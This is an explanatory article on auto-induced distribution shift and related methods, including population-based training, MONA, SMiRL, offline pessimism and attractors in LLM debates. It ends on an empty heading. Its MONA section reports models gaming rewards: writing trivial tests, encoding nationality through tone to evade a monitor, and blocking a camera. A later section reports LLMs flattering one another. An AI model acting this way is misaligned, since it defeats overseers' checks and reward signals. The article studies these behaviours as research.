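The researchers then added *population-based training*, which developers use to tune learners automatically. Many learners train in parallel, and after every interval of T steps, the program overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was as myopic as before, and the program scored it only on the last step of the interval. Even so, learners in large populations failed often. Failures became more common as populations grew from 10 to 1,000 learners, because a larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to invest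 in its future, and the copying step then spreads it. Shorter intervals also made failures more common, because the program copied learners more often.

The passing and failing runs used the same reward and prediction error, so the result is strong evidence that the choice of training procedure alone can create steering.

### Time and correlation

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, the outer procedure works over a longer period than the learner inside it. A cooperating learner loses 1/2 in reward immediately and gains 1 a step later, so a comparison made several steps later includes the gain. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with an outer copy of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared when T was greater than 1 and disappeared when T was 1.

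This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training failed even with T = 1. The researchers suggest that this method also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably collecting the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table. A program that copies whichever learner scores best therefore tends to copy cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the score on that step.

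In their example, five cooperating agents with T = 1 each earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the program replaces a second agent with a copy of it. At the next step the second agent also earns 1/2, because its previous move was cooperation, but the original defector now earns −1/2. One step later both defectors earn −1/2, less than the three remaining cooperators, and copies of cooperators begin to replace them. Each agent that becomes a defector therefore gains for one step and then earns less than the cooperators.

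Correlation alone misled one learner that had no outer procedure. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so it averaged the immediate reward of each action, and had it act randomly 10% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous move mostly receives the rewards in the top left and bottom right of the table, where cooperation looks better. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

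In 10 of 30 runs, the learner failed by learning to cooperate. For this to happen, the researchers had to give it one artificial memory of being punished for defecting and set the previous move to cooperation. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. Once established, the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

In the failing runs, the estimated values of both actions stayed close to −0.07. An earlier result by Bell and colleagues, summarized in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), helps explain why the two values never separated. When rewards depend on the learner's own policy, methods of this kind cannot converge to a policy that stops looking best once the learner follows it. Constant cooperation is such a policy, because a learner that always cooperated would earn 1/2 by defecting once. If it kept defecting,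 its rewards would fall to −1/2 and cooperation would look better again.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested whether the same training method would matter in a setting more like a product than the unit tests, which contain only one thing to learn. They simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click, and the site puts that article at the top. Readers of that type then become more or less loyal to the site in proportion to their interest in the top article, and this affects who visits. Their interest in the article's topic also grows, which affects what they click.

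The researchers trained groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, comparing their accuracy every 10 steps. They repeated this 20 times with matched random seeds. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and readers' interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

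The simulation's rules guarantee that readers change under any recommender, so only the extra change under population-based training, compared with ordinary training, counts as evidence. That extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This is plausible, but the threshold is weaker evidence than the comparison between training methods. A narrower audience is easier to predict, so some recommenders may have passed 60% because their readers had already changed.

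The pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the site began with a roughly even mix of readers and when loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests change too fast, the prediction task changes before the outer procedure can take advantage.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

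When learners swap environments in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of 1. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, cooperation helps a competitor. Swapping also breaks the correlation, because the previous move in each environment was made by a different learner. It returned the results of both unit tests to near those of plain learners and stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in every run. However, with 10 learners and a comparison after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

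Context swapping failed in the news simulation. The method needs environments that stay alike and do not affect one another, but audiences soon diverge as they respond to their recommenders. Although the copies began with identical readers, a recommender that had adapted to one audience was badly prepared for the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when used without population-based training, and made no significant difference to how much the readers changed when used with it.

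Even a perfect version would only remove a recommender's incentive to change its readers, and the recommender may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because they would not want a system that actively prevents people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

### Limiting the training horizon with MONA

Context swapping tries to keep a learner from collecting future benefits. A later method removes those benefits from the training signal and has someone else supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call it *MONA*, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each state the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

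$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are useful. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater think an action is better than it is.

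In one of the MONA paper's three experiments, an agent clearly makes its next task easier. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. The first step earns reward if the tests are correct, but not for covering the difficult cases. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. Training with MONA used the same rewards but did not pass credit from the second step back to the first. The model trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

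Because only the flow of credit differed, this is good evidence that rewarding steering caused the easy tests. It is weaker evidence of how readily a model would do this unprompted, because the researchers had instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In a simulated loan office, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the task so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality,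 the model's decisions became much less accurate. The same change did not affect the decisions of a model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality. The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the concealment, because the model conveyed nationality in the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using the released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an agent with ordinary training did this in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never did this and performed the intended task 99.9% of the time.

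### What MONA costs

Those Camera Dropbox results relied on ideal approval, which the researchers computed from a policy that already behaved correctly. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples. His best agent never blocked the camera, but it performed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent with so little ability has few chances to block the camera. It is therefore unclear whether learned approval would remain safe with enough training to make the agent useful.

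In the loan office, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a second, frozen model finish the task and using its result as the approval. The hidden signals returned. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. The more approval depends on real outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

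Approval that does not depend on outcomes can also rule out good actions that an overseer fails to recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that merely recognizes the expected tests and prints their answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

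Krueger and colleagues' tests suggest another weakness in MONA, whose guarantee covers only the objective used to train each agent. If developers train twenty MONA agents and keep the one with the highest total reward over whole tasks, they are in effect running a round of population-based training, which could favor an agent that happens to set up easier tasks for itself.

### From toy environments to real systems

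In a simulation, researchers can run the same world twice and change only the training method, but the bank can't. Its applicants also change with the seasons, the economy and government policy, so a rise in defaults after the bank installs a new model does not by itself show that the model caused it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that shift both in response to the model and for outside reasons like these.

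Simulations are much less useful for estimating how often learners steer in practice. In the unit tests, a single prediction or move completely controls the next state. A real recommender would have to detect a faint, delayed effect among many others, and might never do so. It could also find kinds of influence that the simulation leaves out. Only studies of real users, and of language models trained on user feedback, can show how large the effect is. The simulations do suggest looking for steering where systems are selected over longer periods. For example, a company that tries several recommenders on separate groups of users for a month, then keeps the most accurate, is selecting over a longer period than a single click, even if each recommender learns only from clicks.

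*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by one of the creators of the prisoner's dilemma test, explains why the results would be hard to interpret if the test were given directly to a language model. The test evaluates learning algorithms. A finished model has to get its goal from somewhere, and if a prompt supplies it, the model's answer may depend on the wording. A model might also cooperate because it imitates the far-sighted people in its training text. The post suggests training the model further on the game with credit for immediate rewards only, and would treat continued cooperation after that as a serious warning. But the original paper is probably in the model's training data, so a capable model might recognize the test and defect for that reason.

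## What happens when agents are built to seek familiar states?

The learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests steered even though their designers had tried to prevent it. Other designers deliberately train agents to stay near familiar states, usually because a learned policy depends on its data. In a state unlike any in that data, the policy's next action may be little better than a guess.

### How small errors compound

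The problem is easiest to see in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the expert is a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane, and the program drifts slightly to the right. No recording shows the road from there or how to steer back, so the program is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it even further from the situations in the recordings.

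Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the states that the expert visits, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. If J now stands for total cost, so that lower is better, the copy π and the expert π* satisfy

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a longer task gives the copy more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps that can go wrong afterward. If a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of making its first mistake, and gets every later step wrong too, it averages about 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

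Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The expert drives first, and a copy trains on the recordings. Then the copy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The next copy trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. Once a copy has drifted to the right a few times, the data include examples of how to steer back.

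With DAgger, the extra penalty over T steps is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 3 and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200. But if a single wrong action can send the car off a cliff, the expert can't repair it, so u can be as large as T and the limit again grows with the square of T. In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

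DAgger makes the states an agent reaches familiar, rather than making the agent prefer familiar states. An expert has to label those states, and the agent has to act while it is still unreliable. When either is too expensive or dangerous, designers can try to keep the agent where it already has data.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and later work suggests that plain copying is often less fragile. A copy that is wrong on 0.1% of steps in runs of 100 steps might make one mistake in every tenth run, or be wrong throughout one run in a thousand. If mistakes are irreversible, the scattered ones do far more damage, and the bound has to allow for them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze training with log loss, which penalizes a copy more when it gave the expert's action less probability. They bound how far the copy's whole runs differ from the expert's,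 instead of adding up errors step by step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the copy uses one network for all steps, the performance gap between the copy and the expert grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies do relatively worse. But they prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random. They also accept that copying can be unstable in practice for reasons current theory doesn't capture. So compounding error is a real risk, but its size depends on the loss, the expert and whether mistakes can be undone.

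### SMiRL, step by step

The most direct way to keep an agent in familiar states is to reward it for being in them. Berseth and colleagues do this with SMiRL ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), which uses the log p(s) introduced earlier as the reward.

Each episode starts with a nearly empty record of past states. In Tetris, the density model p lists, for each of the board's 40 squares, the share of time so far that a block has filled it. After each action, the agent receives the log of the probability that this model gives to the new board. The program then adds the board to the record and updates the shares.

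If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty gives a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.11, and finding it full gives log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the square keeps to that pattern, the reward averages about −0.33 per step. For a square that is full half the time, the average is −0.69. The agent therefore does best when each square is almost always full or almost always empty. Over a whole episode, this reward pushes the agent to lower the entropy of its state-visitation distribution, which means spreading its time less widely over different states.

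The policy sees the current state, the parameters of the density model and the number of steps so far. It needs all three because the same board can earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in another, depending on the states that came before it. Given this information, the reward follows fixed rules that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn. The policy can also learn to change what counts as familiar. Each new state makes up a smaller share of the record, from a tenth at the tenth state to a five-hundredth at the five-hundredth, so an agent that is going to settle somewhere new should move early.

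### What the agents learned

Berseth and colleagues used a small version of Tetris, with a board 4 squares wide and 10 high and three-square pieces. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. It had learned to clear rows because a board that fills up keeps producing new patterns. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs, although their reward had no term for damage.

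The researchers also estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited. They compared SMiRL with a policy that acts at random and with RND, a method that rewards novelty.

| Game | SMiRL | Random | RND (seeks novelty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 5.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −13.2 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −23.4 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 177.1 | 180.0 | 197.2 |
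| River Raid (Atari) | 274.9 | 269.1 | 264.4 |

The scales differ between games, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In Tetris and Doom, the SMiRL agents kept to a much narrower range of states than random play did, so the environment alone does not explain the result. In Berzerk the difference was small, and in River Raid the SMiRL agent visited a slightly wider range than random play did.

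Simulated humanoid robots faced physical versions of the same problem. One started out sliding toward a cliff at 1 meter per second and learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. Another stood on a pedestal while the researchers pushed it and threw boxes at it, and a third had to stay on a treadmill. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tasks. Agents trained to seek novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since falling produces many unusual poses.

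The SMiRL reward doesn't include the game score, so these agents did well only because familiar states were also favorable. Losing at Tetris, being hit by a fireball and falling off a cliff all lead to unusual observations. But Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they expected familiarity to be hard to maintain there, so the results don't show how often familiar states are favorable in other tasks.

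### Accepting surprise now for less of it later

In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent but can't enter a safe room on the far side. The doors on the way are in different places in each episode, so looking for them means seeing unfamiliar things. The best SMiRL agents searched for them anyway, and their surprise was higher at the start of the episode but much lower once they reached the room.

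Searching for a safe room can reduce total surprise even if it raises surprise at first. Suppose an agent that stays among the enemies experiences 2 units of surprise per step. Searching brings 3 units per step for 20 steps, after which the safe room brings 0.5 per step. Over an episode of 500 steps, staying adds up to 1,000 units and searching to 300. The searching agent has the lower total after 34 steps. An agent that considered only the next step would never start searching, since 3 is more than 2. In SMiRL the benefit also takes longer to appear, because the density model still reflects the hallways and at first rates the quiet room as unusual.

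An agent must also discover that the safe room exists. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach it, so Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places during training. A novelty bonus also improved the robot's walking on the treadmill. An agent built to seek familiar states may therefore need some incentive to visit unfamiliar ones to find the best place to settle.

### The dark room

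SMiRL leads to useful skills only in an unstable world, where surprises keep coming unless the agent acts to prevent them. Tetris is unstable because new pieces keep falling. In a stable world, where little happens unless the agent makes it happen, the easiest way to avoid surprise is to do nothing.

Neuroscientists and philosophers know a version of this difficulty as the *dark-room problem*. SMiRL draws on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep surprise low. Critics objected that, if this were true, people would look for a dark, quiet room where nothing surprising happens and stay there, even though they would starve.

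Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). Their main answer is that surprise depends on the model a creature uses to predict its sensations. The critics assume that the creature minimizes H(s), the entropy of its sensations alone. On Friston's account, it minimizes H(s|m), the entropy of its sensations given its model m. Evolution and development have given people a model that predicts light, food, company and movement, so a dark room surprises them, and increasingly so as they get hungry. A cave fish would stay in the dark because it has a different model.

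This answers the objection as stated, but it makes the theory depend on what the model predicts. If hunger counts as surprising no matter how often it happens, the prediction of being fed functions much like a reward for eating. Friston's principle can then explain why people leave dark rooms, but only with a separate account of where those predictions come from.

The reply that people leave a dark room because they have a lasting expectation of food doesn't apply to plain SMiRL. Berseth and colleagues contrast their method with others that build the task into a fixed prior, a set of expectations the agent has from the start. A SMiRL agent gets its expectations from the current episode. It would therefore have no reason to leave a dark room, and the method depends on an environment that keeps disturbing the agent.

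Some SMiRL agents did find the equivalent of a dark room. In Doom, they learned to die as quickly as possible because the game then restarted in a state they had already seen. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could limit itself to a few different boards by quickly stacking pieces in one tower and ending the game early. The researchers stopped this by clearing the board after a loss while letting the episode and its record continue. SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris without losing, but this result partly depends on that rule, which removed an easier way to avoid surprise.

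The researchers also tried giving the agent expectations in advance, which is close to what Friston, Thornton and Clark describe. When they filled the record with a chosen Tetris board, such as a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its pieces to match. They also started the record of a robot that was rewarded for walking with eight walking sequences of 256 steps each, and the robot learned faster and fell less. In both cases, the designers steered the agent by choosing what it would treat as familiar.

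### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past behavior and can't try anything new during training. A hospital might train an agent on old treatment records because experimenting on patients would be too dangerous. The agent's estimates for rarely tried actions are unreliable, and it can't correct them before people start using it.

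Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, handle this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty whenever they estimate an action's value:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\hat{r}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big]-\Gamma(s,a)$$

The first two terms estimate the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The penalty Γ is large where the log has little data. Pessimism subtracts this penalty, while methods that encourage exploration often add a similar term. The calculation starts at the last step of the task and works backward, so the next state's value already includes its own penalties. An action can therefore receive a low value because it leads toward poorly recorded states, even if the log contains plenty of data about the action itself.

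In a one-step example, a log contains 400 trials of action A, whose true average reward is 0.5, and 4 trials of action B, whose true average reward is 0.8. Single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the uncertainty in an average over N trials is 1/√N. The penalty is twice this uncertainty, and both averages in the log happen to exactly match the true ones.

| | Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
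|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 400 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Action B | 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The agent picks A and loses 0.3 each time, although B is better and has the higher average in the log. B would need at least 26 trials with the same average before the agent would pick it.

Designers accept this loss because the penalty makes an agent less likely to choose actions that look good only by luck. Suppose we replace B with twenty worthless actions, each tried once and each with a true average of 0. By luck alone, the best of them will show a reward of about 1.9. An agent without a penalty will nearly always pick one of these actions over A. With the penalty, it does so only about 15% of the time. Raising the penalty to three times the uncertainty brings this below 1%, but B would then need 45 trials.

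*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that if the true averages lie within their estimated ranges, a pessimistic agent loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. Here that limit is 1.0, and the actual loss is 0.3. The log has to cover one good way of acting, but not all the bad ones. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with a simple linear structure, no method can do much better in the worst case. So the agent rejects B mostly because of what the log leaves out, and a better method for analyzing the same log would be of limited help.

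### Leading the agent back

Penalizing unfamiliar actions helps an agent stay near its data, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do if something pushes it away. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, therefore penalize unfamiliar *states* as well. Their method, PessORL, adds this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{unfamiliar}}\big[\hat{V}(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data}}\big[\hat{V}(s)\big]\Big)$$

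The term lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states and raises that of states in the data, with λ setting its strength. The program trains several models to predict what happens next and treats a state as more unfamiliar the more their predictions disagree. An agent that follows the resulting values tends to move back toward states in the data. The data contains no rewards from unfamiliar states, so the agent avoids them without evidence that they are bad.

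The closest test of whether an agent can find its way back to familiar states used two mazes. The agents learned from a log of about 1,000 expert runs, all from the same starting point to the same goal. Li and colleagues then started the agents at random points, so many began in places no expert had visited. PessORL scored higher than the other methods in both mazes.

They also tested simulated walking robots. The comparison with conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the most useful one, because PessORL is CQL with the extra penalty on states. In this selection of their results, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and higher scores are better:

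| Robot and data | Plain copying | CQL | PessORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 29.7 | 63.0 | 76.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 16.1 | 75.3 | 89.7 |
| Ant, medium and expert | 66.5 | 34.4 | 50.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 94.2 | 80.2 | 71.3 |

PessORL did better than CQL on most tasks, but each average comes from only four training runs, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. When the data came from experts, simply copying it often matched or beat both methods. Li and colleagues think the two methods sometimes assigned values that were too low to unfamiliar states and actions. These scores are also weaker evidence than the maze test that an agent returns to familiar states, because a robot can walk better without ever having left them.

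Designers can also give a robot a separate policy for returning to familiar states during a task. The one in *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin et al., 2022) takes over when a disturbance has moved the robot away from its training data. It moves the robot toward states where the data are denser, and then the ordinary policy continues. This helps only if the task can still succeed from there. For example, returning the arm to a familiar position is of little use if the robot has dropped the part it was carrying.

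### The cost of staying put

Pessimism can reinforce itself if the next log records the agent's own behavior. Suppose the agent in the earlier example picks A another 10,000 times, with the same average reward. A's pessimistic value rises from 0.4 to 0.48, while B still has four trials and a value of −0.2. The agent now has even more reason to choose A, although it has learned nothing new about B.

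In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) explains that an agent can either gather data by exploring or inherit a dataset and use pessimism to guard against gaps in it. When the inherited data are poor, he recommends collecting more before deploying the new policy. But a pessimistic agent is badly suited to collecting more data.

In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) try to make such an agent explore the edge of familiar territory, where uncertainty is moderate and it can still recover from mistakes. The agent's policy stays fixed while it collects data, so that engineers can test its behavior beforehand.

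Simply paying the agent for being at the edge works badly. It goes to one spot there and stays, which the researchers call "parking". They use a reward that depends on how the agent moves:

$$r'=\alpha(s)\,\langle\nabla U(s),\Delta s\rangle+\beta(s)\,\langle W\nabla U(s),\Delta s\rangle$$

U(s) is the uncertainty in state s, Δs is the agent's step, and ∇U points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. Each pair of angle brackets gives a large positive number if the step goes in the direction listed beside it and a negative number if it goes the opposite way.

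The term with α brings the agent to the edge, where uncertainty equals the target level. α is positive below that level, so the agent earns reward for moving outward, and negative above it, so the agent earns reward for coming back. At the edge, α is zero, and the term with β keeps the agent moving. The matrix W turns the direction of rising uncertainty by a right angle so that it points along the edge, and β is largest at the target level.

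The sideways term is necessary because uncertainty doesn't change along the edge. An agent rewarded only for changes in uncertainty would get no reward for moving along the edge and no net reward for any loop that ended where it began.

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional navigation task, with five training runs. An agent rewarded only for its location stayed in a small part of the edge, and its average speed along it was close to zero. With the new reward, the agent kept circling the uncertain region and rarely entered it. When the researchers also rewarded it for reaching a goal, it circled for most of the episode and headed for the goal near the end.

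This is good evidence that the reward prevents parking in a simple setting. But the researchers wrote the uncertainty function by hand, and a real robot would have to estimate it and could be wrong about where the dangerous region begins. In more than two dimensions, the edge also extends in many directions, so the agent might repeat one loop and leave the rest unexplored. The experiment measured where the agent went, but not how much a policy retrained on the new data would improve.

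## Do language models pull conversations toward their own habits?

SMiRL agents settle into familiar states because Berseth and colleagues rewarded them for it. Chatbot developers have little reason to add such a reward, but long conversations between chatbots still often settle into recognizable patterns. Two copies of GPT-4o mini that were supposed to disagree about medical marijuana ended up complimenting each other's commitment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4 with no task usually ended up exchanging thanks and spiritual verse.

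Researchers call such an end state an *attractor*, a term from the study of physical systems. For example, the bottom of a bowl is an attractor because a marble released anywhere on the side of the bowl rolls there.

### Debates between copies of a model

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates on 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. Each debate began with a neutral message about the topic and lasted 20 turns. One debater had reasons to support a statement, and the other had reasons to oppose it. In *self-play*, two copies of the same model debated, which shows how that model behaves without influence from a different one. In *mixed play*, two different models debated.

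To compare endings, the researchers used a program that turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies get similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic, because otherwise a reply about zoos and one about tuition fees would differ mainly in subject. A model's *endpoint* is the position of its last reply.

In self-play, the models' average paths began in the same region and then diverged, each toward its own region. The assigned roles might have caused this, so Ko and Geiping repeated the conversations with both copies as neutral "discussants". The models again moved toward different regions. They also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the endings were similar.

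It is less clear how distinct these regions are. Ko and Geiping give each model A a separation score:

$$S(A)=\min_{B\neq A}\frac{d^{2}(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here d²(A,B) is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of another model B, and W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own center, μ_A. All eight models that debated themselves score above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, and the researchers take this as a sign of separation. But the score can't fall below 1, because the squared distance always splits into three parts:

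$$d^{2}(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^{2}$$

Dividing by W(A) therefore gives at least 1, whatever the models do. Two models whose endpoints filled exactly the same region would score 2.

The paper also makes a more informative comparison, between how far apart the models' average endpoints are and how much endpoints vary within a single model. The distance between models is larger than the variation within a model for Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but not for the other five. For those five, endings on different topics were also further apart than the openings were. The marble analogy therefore fits only loosely, because most models move toward a broad region that still depends on the topic.

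### Which model pulls the other

To measure influence between models, let s_A be model A's endpoint in self-play on some topic, and m_{A|B} its endpoint on the same topic when it debates model B. *Pair contraction* measures how much closer together two models end when they debate each other than when each debates itself:

$$C_{AB}=1-\frac{\lVert m_{A|B}-m_{B|A}\rVert}{\lVert s_A-s_B\rVert}$$

The *pull* on A measures how far A has moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to B's:

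$$\alpha_{A|B}=\frac{(m_{A|B}-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^{2}}$$

A pull of 0 means that A ended level with its usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that it moved all the way to B's. The *dominance* of A over B is the difference between the two pulls:

$$\Delta_{A\succ B}=\alpha_{B|A}-\alpha_{A|B}$$

Suppose all endpoints lie on a line, and in self-play A ends at 0 and B at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 2 and B at 5. The gap shrinks from 10 to 3, so contraction is 70%. The pull is 0.2 on A and 0.5 on B, and A's dominance is 0.3.

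Contraction averaged 23.6% across 17 pairings. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, a pair that ended slightly further apart than in self-play. Some contraction would probably occur even if neither model changed its habits, because two debaters in one conversation respond to the same arguments, while the self-play endpoints come from separate conversations.

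The pull varied widely between models:

| Model | Partners | Average pull toward partner | Spread of its self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.665 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 0.588 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 5 | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku | 5 | 0.266 | 0.300 |

GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so its high figure may not hold for other partners. The formula can also give a positive pull when the partner has no influence, because it starts from a particular self-play ending. If that ending was unusual for the model, its next conversation will probably end closer to its own average, and on average the formula counts this return as movement toward the partner. This error should be larger for models whose endings vary more, so it may explain part of the high values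 for GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron.

It can't easily explain why Claude Haiku moved least, because Haiku's endings vary more across topics than those of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, and all three moved further toward their partners. Haiku's dominance was also clear over four of its five partners, ranging from 0.263 over Grok to 0.538 over Nemotron. Against Qwen, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

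Models also moved off the line between the two self-play endpoints, by an average of 0.82 times the line's length. But self-play endings on different topics already differ by 0.75 on the same measure, so only a little of this movement comes from pairing different models.

### Habits that spread

Distances between lists of numbers don't reveal what the models were doing. Ko and Geiping therefore had another language model score each reply for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary, which means comments on the conversation itself. To measure how much a trait spreads from A to B, they subtracted B's average score in self-play from its average score in debates with A:

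$$\tau_{B\leftarrow A}=\bar f_{B|A}-\bar f_{B}$$

In self-play, Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for meta-commentary and Qwen scored 0.116. Haiku's partners also scored higher for meta-commentary with Haiku than in self-play, by 0.151 on average. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, whose partners' flattery scores rose by 0.116, and less from Qwen and GPT-4o mini.

Haiku interrupted a debate about banning cell phones to ask whether the two models had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the question and began commenting on the conversation too. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite opened with mild appreciation, GPT-4o mini returned it, and eventually the two mostly thanked each other.

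These comparisons show more clearly than the distances that a model's partner affects its behavior, because the model stays the same while the partner changes. But they don't show that Gemini adopted Haiku's habit, because when one debater asks whether the debate has become circular, the other can hardly answer without discussing the debate. Replacing Haiku with another partner halfway through would show whether Gemini kept commenting on the debate on its own.

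### When Claude talks to Claude

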